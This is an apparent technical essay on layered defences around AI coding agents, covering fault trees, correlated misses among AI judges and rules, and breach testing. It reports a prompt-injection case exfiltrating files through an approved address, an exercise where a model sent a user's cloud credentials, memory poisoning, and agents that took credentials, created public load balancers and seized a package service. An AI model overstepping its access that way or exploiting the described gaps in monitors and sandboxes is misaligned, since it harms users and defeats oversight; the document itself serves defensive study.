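Suppose the shop's filter keeps its settings on the same machine as the sandbox, and a developer has left a personal database password there. An attacker who breaks out of the sandbox can change the filter's settings and use the developer's password instead of the agent's limited credential. S now causes the filter to fail and makes the credential's limits irrelevant, so {R, S, C, F} shrinks to {R, S}, and even an attacker without the administrator account has to beat only two layers instead of four.

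One of those two is the reviewer. Anthropic reports that a comparable feature in Claude Code, its coding agent, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they run, so it misses about one in six. In those cases the agent went too far by itself, and an adaptive attacker could get past the reviewer more often. If the reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent, text that fooled one may also fool the other, and how often that happens has to be measured.

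### Separating the layers and what it costs

The most direct repair is to give each layer its own administrator and credentials. If the shop also moves the filter and the developer's password off the host machine, each of the four layers can fail by itself or through its own administrator. That gives 16 minimal cut sets, but each has four members.

Having separate administrators slows changes that affect several layers, including in an emergency, and a small shop may not have four administrators. It could let one person manage the reviewer and the sandbox while another manages the credential and the filter. An attacker would then need at least two failures, such as the theft of both administrators' accounts. This separation is lost if the accounts share anything else, such as a mailbox that receives password resets for both.

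Cloud providers also offer limits on what individual administrators can allow. *Permission GuardRails*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends capping permissions for the whole organisation with policies that grant no access themselves but limit what others can grant. Google Cloud's *Preventative controls for acceptable resource configurations* describes constraints that block a forbidden configuration even for someone whose role would otherwise allow it. With such a cap, an attacker who took over the credential's administrator still could not open the customer database to the agent. But somebody can edit the cap, so the account with that power becomes the single point of failure. The gain comes from using that account rarely and requiring two people to unlock it. AWS recommends these caps for rules that seldom change, because frequent exceptions would bring the account back into daily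 use.

The zero-trust rule of *least privilege*, which means granting only the access needed, applies to services and programs as well as to people. AWS's *Preventative controls* suggests switching off cloud services that a business doesn't expect to use, which reduces what an intruder can do with a stolen account. It is safest to keep valuable credentials away from an agent altogether. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, the user's credentials stay on the host. The virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a session token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

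Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder instead of a real password, according to Anthropic's documentation. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the password when a request goes to a permitted site. The attacker can't steal the password, because the agent never sees it, but can still use it through the proxy for as long as the attack lasts. The method also has practical drawbacks, because the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and some signed uploads fail. On macOS, the sandbox blocks a masked credential file completely, so tools that need the file don't work.

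A network control is of little use if the workload can change it. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI created public load balancers with credentials they had taken. Public load balancers accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines, so the agents may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries.

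Claude Code's filtering proxy runs outside the sandbox, and on Linux a sandboxed command has no other connection to the network. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files. Users can turn off the file restrictions and keep the network ones, but Anthropic warns that a command could then edit a startup file and widen its own access later. Most database drivers and some other tools ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved address. Developers may respond by exempting those tools from the sandbox, and an exempted command runs with the user's full access.

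Stronger isolation means running the agent's code in a virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside that kernel and would keep working if an attacker gained full control inside it. Anthropic at first ran the whole agent in the virtual machine, but any start-up failure then made the product unusable. It moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside.

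Many companies run software on each computer to detect signs of an attack, but isolation also kept this layer from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. When the shop adds a layer, it should check what the other layers can still monitor.

Layers should also refuse by default when they break. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing. In the shop's fault tree, S would then be true without any effort by the attacker. A stricter setting makes the program exit instead, and another stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. These settings can prevent the agent from finishing its work. On native Windows, where this sandbox doesn't run, the first setting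 prevents Claude Code from starting at all. For an agent that fixes bugs, losing work is usually better than exposing customer records.

The last repair is to hold irreversible actions, such as deleting a backup or publishing a release, until a person approves them. People are a different kind of layer from an AI reviewer, but they tire. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. After Anthropic added a sandbox where routine commands could run without asking, requests fell by 84%, which leaves people more attention for the actions that matter. The approver also has to understand the request, and Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands. Sometimes a designer can remove the dangerous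 action, as Cowork does when it opens a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion.

### How maps go wrong

A fault tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Cowork's outbound filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's service because the product depends on it. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The address was on the approved list, so the filter let the files through without any part of the sandbox failing.

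Anthropic now treats an approved address as permission to use every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

The online shop could have the same problem. Suppose a developer copied real customer records into the repository as test data, and the filter approves a site where anyone can open an account and upload files. The attacker then doesn't need to escape the sandbox or open the database. The reviewer is the only layer left on this route, so {R} is a minimal cut set. A team that had named its asset as the database, rather than the records and any copies of them, would probably not have drawn this route.

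An attack can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

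Supporting services are easy to leave out because people don't think of them as part of security. After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Software that a company writes itself to connect components also needs close review. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation tools in its products were dependable, but its own filtering proxy failed.

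Some layers on a reviewer's list are switched off or cover less than the reviewer assumes. A reviewer might tick "sandbox" because the team uses Claude Code, which has one, but the sandbox is off until somebody turns it on. Even then, according to Anthropic's documentation, it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate rules, so the file-reading tool may still open a folder that the sandbox hides from commands.

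A layer can also come into effect too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings first. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run before the user saw the question. Anthropic received three reports of such vulnerabilities between mid-2025 and January 2026, and now delays reading the settings until the user agrees.

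The Claude Code documentation includes a short check that the sandbox is working, in which the user asks the agent to run a few commands. Commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. The shop's tester likewise has to try to get past every layer on the map from the attacker's position stated in the invariant.

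## Estimating how often all the layers miss together

The shop's loss rate of one attack in 10,000 came from multiplying the miss rates of its four layers, each one in ten. This product rule is the usual numerical argument for adding layers, but it works only if the layers miss independently. Researchers who have checked this have often found that layers of the same kind miss together much more often than the rule predicts.

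### The product rule

Suppose two layers each inspect every command from the shop's coding agent, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 harmful commands, the first layer lets 100 through. If the second layer also misses 10% of those, 10 commands get past both, which is the 1% that the product rule predicts. But the 100 commands that the first layer missed may be unusually deceptive. If the second layer misses 40 of them, the joint miss rate is 4%. In the worst case it misses all 100, and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as with the first layer alone.

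The layers are independent if knowing that one of them missed a command does not change the chance that the other missed it too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that inspect the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule. In the second term, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each layer misses 10%, the second term is 9% times ρ, so a correlation of only 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.8%. The second layer is still worth having, because it stops 72% of what the first lets through, though this is less than the 90% expected under the product rule.

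### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers can miss together because they share accounts or machines, which a fault tree can show. Layers with nothing in common can also miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for all of them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for a method called N-version programming. Several programmers separately write a program to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all the inputs gives:

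joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is again the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the programmers never communicated.

In the shop, suppose that 80% of harmful commands are routine and each layer misses 5% of them, while 20% are hard and each layer misses 30%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Both layers miss 0.25% of the routine commands and 9% of the hard ones, which comes to 2% of all harmful commands, twice the 1% that the product rule gives.

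Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to programs written by programmers from the same population. For two different kinds of layer, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both kinds, but it can be zero or negative if different cases are hard for each, which is the mathematical reason for combining different kinds of layer.

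Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. All 27 programs then ran on the same million test cases.

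Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Based on their individual failure rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Common failures also occurred in programs from different universities, so a shared background at one university doesn't explain the pattern. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

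Knight and Leveson cautioned that this result came from one application and fairly short programs, and that it shows only that extra versions may help less than the product rule predicts, not that they are useless. The question has become more practical since then because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. If the same model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to assume their mistakes will be independent.

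### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include shared causes in an estimate is the beta-factor model from reliability engineering. It treats a fraction β of each layer's misses as coming from causes that make every layer miss at once, and the rest as independent.

For two layers that miss 10% each, with β at 0.1, the calculation has three steps:

1. Shared causes account for a tenth of each layer's misses, so both layers miss 1% of attacks together for this reason.
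2. Each layer also misses 9% of attacks independently, and both do so by coincidence in 9% × 9%, or about 0.8%.
3. The joint miss rate is the sum, about 1.8%, instead of the product rule's 1%.

The product rule's error grows with the number of layers. A third layer of the same quality brings the joint miss rate down to about 1.1%, where the product rule gives 0.1%. Adding more layers can't bring the rate below 1%, because the shared causes make every layer miss. With three layers in place, the team would gain more by removing a shared cause than by adding a fourth layer.

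The beta-factor model is crude because it covers only single failures and failures of the whole group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its guidance on common-cause failures that plant operators have mostly replaced it with methods that also allow for some of the components failing together. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce or a simple estimate is enough. Most security teams are in that position.

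The nuclear industry can estimate these shares from decades of plant records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the shared proportion at about 1.07% for one type of failure in a pair of pumps. The figure was 3.47% for failures with an environmental cause and 1.94% for those with a human cause. A single value for β therefore hides a lot of variation, and a value borrowed from another system is little more than a guess.

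Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee a low β either. The NRC warns that components from different manufacturers may still have the same design, and will probably share an environment and maintenance practices. Even clearly different designs can contain similar parts. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, packing failed in pumps driven by electric motors and in pumps driven by turbines.

### Early measurements on security products

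Organisations combined security products for years with little evidence of how well the combinations worked. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that such evidence was rare, and their group was one of the few to collect it. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers used decoy machines to gather 1,599 malware samples over 178 days. They ran the samples through 32 antivirus engines and found significant gains from using more than one.

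A larger commercial test had less encouraging results. *Correlation of Detection Failures* (2013), by Stefan Frei of the testing firm NSS Labs, covered intrusion-prevention systems, firewalls and antivirus products. According to SecurityWeek, the firm tested 37 products from 24 vendors with 1,711 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. No single product detected every exploit, and only 19 of the 606 possible pairs of products (3%) did so together.

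The 3% figure sounds worse than it is, because a pair that missed one exploit out of 1,711 counted as a failure, just like a pair that missed hundreds. The figure therefore doesn't give a joint miss rate. More usefully, the study found that failures were significantly correlated across many kinds of device, and Frei concluded that buyers tend to overestimate how much protection a combination gives them. eWEEK reported that vendors tend to build their defences from the same threat data, which is a likely common cause of these failures and one that buyers can't see by comparing brand names.

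These two sets of results are compatible. A second product usually catches something that the first one missed, but how much depends on the pair. A buyer therefore needs to know how many more attacks the whole stack would detect with the new product added. Boggs, Du and Stolfo proposed measuring this in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*. They linked the email, network traffic and program file from the same attack to compare products that inspect different things.

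All of these tests are history as far as product quality goes, because the products and the attacks have changed.

### Rules and AI judges as layers

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made a similar measurement for the layers that companies now put around AI agents. The study used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". It measured misses on the 560 labelled "block".

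One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each looking for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were AI judges, which are language models that assess the proposed action. Three were Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and the fourth was GPT-5.5. Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

The main results below count an action sent for review as caught.

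| Stack | Joint misses predicted by the product rule | Joint misses observed | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% (49 of 560) | 1.21 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 0.2% | 4.6% (26 of 560) | 1.47 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% (9 of 560) | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

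Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both missed the same action nearly five times as often as the product rule predicts. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.46, as if almost half of each judge's misses came from a shared cause. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either of these judges, but the rules and Opus together missed about a quarter as many actions as Haiku and Opus together.

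The last column is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each of them had the stack's typical miss rate. The formula is:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so g is 0.105. ln 0.105 is about −2.25 and ln 0.052 is about −2.96. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.32, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer.

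The measure can be misleading when one layer misses far more attacks than the other. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.74. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. For the pairs of Haiku, Opus and the rules in the table, that value is between 1.00 and 1.06, so the difference between 1.32 and 2.06 reflects a real difference in how much the layers' misses overlap.

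Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions. It and GPT-5.5 together were equivalent to 1.26 layers when an action sent for review counted as a miss. The judges' training may have given them similar blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any language model to assess, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Yang could not separate these explanations. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method.

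### Better scores that add nothing

Teams usually compare layers by how well each performs alone, which can mislead them. In one example from Yang's study, an extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. Based on those figures, a manager would reasonably choose the version with the extra rules.

Yang then checked what the pack would add to a stack that already had three judges. Across the four possible stacks of three judges chosen from four, the original rules caught a total of 86 actions that the stacks had missed. With the extra pack, the total was still 86. All four judges had already caught almost everything the pack newly caught.

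By the same count, adding the remaining judge instead of the rules caught only 22 missed actions. Even a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, caught nine.

A useful layer has to be good at catching what the others miss, and being different from them is not enough. One of the three collections covered cloud services, which the original rules were not written for, and the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions there. Even if a layer that weak fails independently of its partner, it will let through about half of what its partner misses.

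### When escalation to a person counts as a catch

The score also depends on what a team counts as a miss. Some layers can send a doubtful action to a person instead of deciding. The GPT-5.5 judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other layers did so between 2 and 17 times. Yang ran the whole analysis twice, and five conclusions changed.

| Question | Review counts as caught | Review counts as a miss |
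|---|---|---|
| How often does the GPT-5.5 judge miss? | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| How strongly do its misses correlate with the other judges' misses? | Weakly (0.15 to 0.25) | Much like the others (at least 0.33) |
| How many harmful actions does it add to the three Claude judges? | 21 | 13 |
| Do stacks with rules do better than stacks of two judges on the largest collection? | Significantly in 6 of 12 comparisons | Significantly in all 12 |
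| How many layers is a pair with this judge worth? | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

In each case, counting a review as a catch made the judge that often deferred look better. A review is close to a catch if someone reads every escalated command before it runs and usually makes the right decision, but it is a miss if the command runs anyway after ten minutes without an answer. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show which count is right. A team should calculate both, and then measure how its own reviewers perform.

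### Why independence was still not established

The rules and the judges missed together about as often as the product rule predicts. But there were only seven joint misses, and a few more or fewer would change the result considerably, so the sample is too small to rule out a connection between their misses.

Yang tried to show that the layers miss independently by using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any connection large enough to matter. The test used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one layer misses when the other has missed by the odds that it misses when the other has not. Independent layers have an odds ratio of 1. Before collecting the new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang decided that a value between one half and two would be close enough. None of the four pairings of rules with a judge passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible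 with any odds ratio from 0.31 to 10.

A second, looser test required the correlation to be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly connected. Yang rightly concluded from this that passing the test doesn't establish independence.

The choice of test cases also affects the estimate. All three collections came from the project that developed the rules, and its developers had added rules after seeing some of the cases. Yang also tested the layers on another team's collection of 598 risky code snippets, and each layer missed most of them. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another, but the pairs that included rules were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

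The miss rates were also unstable. Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions in one set of results and 21 in another, which used an earlier version of the model. For Opus, the provider supplied a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. The difference between rules and judges remained despite these changes, but a team that wants to know its own joint miss rate has to record which model version answered each time.

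### Why averages fail against an adaptive attacker

A joint miss rate of 1.3% is an average over a fixed set of actions, so it applies when harmful actions arrive in roughly the same mix as in the test. But an adaptive attacker who finds one of the seven actions that got past both the rules and Opus can keep using it, and it may work nearly every time until someone changes the layers.

The attacker still has to find such an action, but a low average gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1.3% chance of success and failed attempts have no consequences, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 72%. For two judges with a joint miss rate of 5.2%, it is more than 99%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts. This is one reason it matters whether somebody notices the failures and stops the attacker in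 time.

The layers' failures can also become more correlated under attack, because a competent attacker looks for whatever the layers share. In the beta-factor model, β describes how often a shared cause comes up in past cases. The shop's administrator account might contribute little to β, but an attacker who knows that the account controls every layer will try to take it over first.

Yang's study did not test an adaptive attacker, and Yang says the results offer no guarantee against one. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, other researchers have shown that attackers can defeat a pipeline of AI safeguards by adapting to it. Their own study tested seven layers around a language model against attackers who knew the defences. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the full stack than estimated by combining the layers' separately measured miss rates. The strongest single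 layer let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, so even a single layer's miss rate depends on the attacker.

The same estimates also understated how often the stack would refuse harmless requests. Any single layer can block a request, so false alarms build up as a team adds layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate measurements suggested that the stack would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in their test, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

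Averages are more informative about ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misreading an instruction and trying to delete the wrong folder. But agents that keep trying can behave like adaptive attackers even with nobody directing them, as OpenAI's test agents did. For such agents, as for human attackers, the product rule and its corrections are best used to choose which layers to combine. The team then has to attack the assembled stack to find out what gets through.

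### One strong layer or several weak ones

If layers overlap this much, a team with a limited budget might do better to spend it all on one very good layer. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that this is often true against an intelligent adversary, because a sufficiently capable attacker can get past any number of weaker layers with little extra effort. For example, several consumer security products would not stop a government's hackers from exploiting unknown software flaws.

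By Yang's figures, the three Claude judges together were equivalent to 1.46 independent layers when reviews count as misses. Suppose the shop has three layers that overlap to the same degree and each miss 10% of attacks. Their joint miss rate is 0.1 to the power of 1.46, or about 3.5%, whereas the product rule would predict 0.1%. A single layer that misses 1% of attacks would therefore let fewer attacks through than these three combined, and would probably be easier to maintain and cause fewer false alarms.

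The result depends on how much the layers' failures overlap. Three layers at 10% match the strong layer if together they are as effective as two independent layers, and they do better if they are more effective than that. Yang's rules and a single judge came close to the effect of two independent layers. OscarD accepts that layers with only a small chance of blocking an attack can be very useful if their failures are not strongly correlated. So the argument is strongest against adding another layer of the same kind, such as a third AI judge, and much weaker against adding a network block or a limit on credentials.

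It also assumes that the strong layer misses only 1%. OscarD notes that people are bad at proving that real systems are safe, and that even carefully checked code may contain an unknown flaw. Suppose there is a one in 40 chance that the strong layer is switched off, badly configured or open to a complete bypass. Its expected miss rate then rises from 1% to about 3.5%, the same as for the three weak layers combined. Such odds are plausible, since Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off until somebody turns it on. The three weak layers have the same problem if one account can switch them all off.

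Another commenter, zeshen, objects that safety engineers don't treat this as a choice. They add a second barrier because even an excellent one can fail, and this doesn't justify making either weak. OscarD replies that limited resources still force a choice. Both points are reasonable, so it seems sensible for the shop to pay for one strong layer first and then add a cheaper layer of a different kind. A second layer that misses 10% would reduce the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1% if its misses were independent of the first layer's, and it would still be in place if the first turned out to be switched off.

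The shop can't choose on miss rates alone, because they don't measure the size of the loss. Suppose an attacker who gets past the 1% layer reaches every customer record, while one who gets past the three weaker layers reaches a single code repository. The shop should probably prefer the weaker layers, even though they let through more than three times as many attacks.

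## Testing the system with one layer already failed

An attack on a complete stack mostly tests the layers in front. If the shop's sandbox stops 94 of 100 attempts, only six reach the layers behind it, and testers learn little from those six about what would happen if the sandbox failed. They can find out by removing the sandbox and attacking the remaining layers, then doing the same for each of the other layers in turn.

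### From assumed breach to chaos engineering

Security firms sell a simple version of this test. Sophos offers a two-week "assumed breach" exercise in which the testers start with a compromised computer or a stolen login. Skipping the break-in saves time, and the result doesn't depend on whether those testers can get past the outer layer. Microsoft has full-time teams of attackers and defenders who practise on its live cloud services. According to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, the defenders don't know whether an intruder they detect is a colleague, so they treat each one as real until they can trace it to the attacking team.

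Exercises like these can also show a boundary holding. Testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into a government organisation's network through an unpatched web server and took full control of the separate part of the network that contained it, but at first they could not reach the rest (CISA, 2024).

An assumed-breach exercise removes the outermost layer and usually leaves the rest in place. Removing any other layer requires fault injection, which reliability engineers traditionally performed on test systems. Chaos engineering, a newer form, injects faults into the live system. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) explains that this is because it is practically impossible to set up a large service realistically in a test environment.

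The best-known example comes from the streaming company Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines running Netflix's live services. It runs only during office hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a larger monthly exercise, Netflix simulates the loss of a whole Amazon cloud region by redirecting traffic away from it, because Netflix can't switch the region off.

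Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

1. The engineers choose a measure of normal operation, in this case how many users start a video each second.
2. They predict that losing the bookmark service will barely affect it.
3. They pick a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups, and make every bookmark request fail for one group.
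4. They compare the groups and try to prove the prediction wrong.

A security test can copy the prediction and the control group, but it needs a different measure. If the shop's outbound filter stopped working, orders would continue as usual and customers would notice nothing, so somebody has to attack the system to reveal the difference. Route Fifty's *Security through chaos engineering* (2018) reported that Aaron Rinehart, then chief enterprise security architect at United Health Group, argued that most organisations discover a failed security control only when it leads to an incident.

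Rinehart helped bring chaos engineering into security. In one experiment, the team predicted that if anyone opened a misconfigured port (an entry point for network connections), "we would immediately detect, block, and alert on the event". *A new approach to security instrumentation* describes how to test this. During an agreed two-hour window, one person, the "Master of Disaster", makes an unauthorised port change on a cloud machine. The team then checks whether the firewall detected and blocked the change, whether the log contained anything useful, and whether the alerting system reacted. If the firewall missed the change, the team also checks whether the configuration management tool found it.

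The prediction was wrong. According to slides by Rinehart (2020), the firewall did not detect or block the change on every machine, because one team's machines had an out-of-sync security policy. The port change also triggered no alert, although the log data indicated a successful audit of the change.

Other experiments start further inside the system. Sbaraglia (2021) assumes that an attacker already controls one workload in a cluster and is quietly scanning neighbouring workloads. The hypothesis is that monitoring will alert the engineers in time to block the scan. *Cloudstrike* automates the injection of security faults on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and its developers used the weaknesses they found to harden the systems.

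The evidence that this practice makes companies safer is thin. Shortridge (2023), in *From Lemons to Peaches*, cites a Cisco study in which companies that made chaos engineering standard practice were twice as likely to achieve high resilience. That is a correlation, and well-run companies may be more likely both to adopt the practice and to be resilient. The case for the method rests more on what individual experiments find, such as the out-of-sync firewall policy.

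### The procedure

For containment, the test has seven steps:

1. **Choose an invariant.** The shop might choose "no customer record reaches an outside machine, even if an attacker dictates every command the agent tries to run".
2. **Grant the position.** Give the tester whatever an attacker would have after the chosen layer failed. For the sandbox, this means running commands on the host machine.
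3. **Remove the layer.** Switch it off or let the tester bypass it, under controlled conditions and with someone ready to stop the test.
4. **Attack towards the asset.** Let the tester change the plan after each obstacle, as an adaptive attacker would.
5. **Record what each later layer did.** Note whether the attempt reached the layer at all, and if so whether the layer stopped it, detected it or missed it.
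6. **Restore the layer.** Then repeat an attack that it used to stop, to make sure it works again.
7. **Repeat.** Do this for every layer, and then for the pairs most likely to fail together.

The team should also run the same attacks with every layer on, as a control, so that it can measure how much difference removing a layer makes.

An attacker may take over a layer, so switching it off doesn't always reproduce its failure. In July 2026, the agents gained control of OpenAI's package service, which gave them a route to the internet. If the service had been switched off, they would have had trouble installing software. Testers should try both switching off and taking over any layer that has its own credentials, network connection or administrator rights.

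The number of pairs grows quickly as layers are added, from six with four layers to 45 with ten. The team can use the map of dependencies to find the pairs that share a host machine, an administrator or a supplier, and test those first. It can then test the pairs that often missed the same cases when measured together.

### An experiment on an agent's memory

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with full counts. The system under test stores an AI agent's memories and retrieves the most relevant ones when the agent answers a question. An attacker can plant false passages among these memories to lead the agent to a wrong answer. Saidi planted 500 of them, aimed at 100 questions.

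The main defence labels suspicious passages and uses the labels during retrieval. One backup layer checks for lures each time a question is asked, and another withholds suspicious passages from the model.

| | Labels bypassed | Labels on |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a planted passage among the top five results | 94 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Correct answers under attack | 40% | 65% |
| Correct answers without an attack | 71% | 68% |

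The improvement under attack was statistically significant, while the small loss without an attack could be due to chance. Saidi also checked that planted passages had reached the list of candidates for all 100 questions before the labels were applied. Without this check, the zero in the table could have meant that the attack had failed for some other reason.

The two later layers had no measurable effect while the labels worked. The lure check made no further difference to which passages the system selected, and the withholding mechanism had nothing to withhold because the labels had already removed every planted passage. The test therefore doesn't show whether either layer would contain a failure of the labels. To find out, Saidi would have to bypass the labels and leave the other two layers on.

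The zero also applies only to this attack. The labelling rule checks for several passages from one session that share an unusual opening, so an attacker who knew the rule could vary the openings. Saidi, who both built and tested the system, assumed the attacker could not inspect or query it.

Researchers can also start with no defences and add them. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) uses an undefended target, two versions with one family of defences each, and a fourth version that combines both families. This shows what each family can do alone, but containment depends on how well the remaining layers work when one fails, and removing a layer tests that. The fourth version also includes two extra controls, so any improvement can't be attributed to the combination alone.

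### A worked example with four layers

Suppose the shop runs the full procedure on its coding agent. The tester dictates the agent's commands and tries to send a fake customer record to a machine that stands in for the internet. Each attempt has to get past the reviewer, then the sandbox, the credential limit and the outbound filter.

The table shows 100 attempts against each version of the stack, with all numbers invented for illustration. For simplicity, the example assumes that a layer always reacts the same way to the same attempt, which a real AI reviewer would not do. "6 of 6" means six attempts reached the layer and it stopped all of them.

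| Switched off | Reviewer stopped | Sandbox stopped | Credential limit stopped | Filter stopped | Records that got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 100 (85 alerts) | 94 of 100 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Reviewer | Off | 94 of 100 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 100 (85 alerts) | Off | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 88 |
| Credential limit | 0 of 100 (85 alerts) | 94 of 100 | Off | 6 of 6 | 0 |
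| Filter | 0 of 100 (85 alerts) | 94 of 100 | 0 of 6 | Off | 6 |
| Reviewer and sandbox | Off | Off | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 88 |
| Sandbox and filter | 0 of 100 (85 alerts) | Off | 0 of 100 | Off | 100 |

With all four layers on, no record gets out, but only the sandbox and the filter stop anything. Without the sandbox, 88 records get out. A manager who saw only the total with all layers on might wrongly conclude that all four work.

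The reviewer raises an alert for 85 attempts but doesn't block them, so all 85 commands run. Perhaps a developer set it to warn instead of block after too many false alarms, and nobody changed it back. With the sandbox off, the same 88 records leave whether the reviewer is on or off, but its alerts are the shop's main chance to notice the attack.

The credential limit stopped none of the attempts that reached it, six in the first run and 100 when the sandbox was off. Its row of zeros wouldn't prove that it had failed if no attempt had reached it, which was the difficulty with Saidi's withholding mechanism. The tester investigates and finds that the database accepts any login from the shop's own network.

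The filter usually failed when the sandbox was off. With the sandbox on, the filter stopped all six attempts that reached it. If the two layers were independent, it should also have stopped most of the 100 attempts that reached it with the sandbox off, but it stopped only 12. In the other 88, the tester added an address to the filter's list of approved addresses, which is stored on the host machine, before sending the record. The tester could not do this in the first six attempts, which reached the network through a gap in the sandbox but did not give the tester control of the host.

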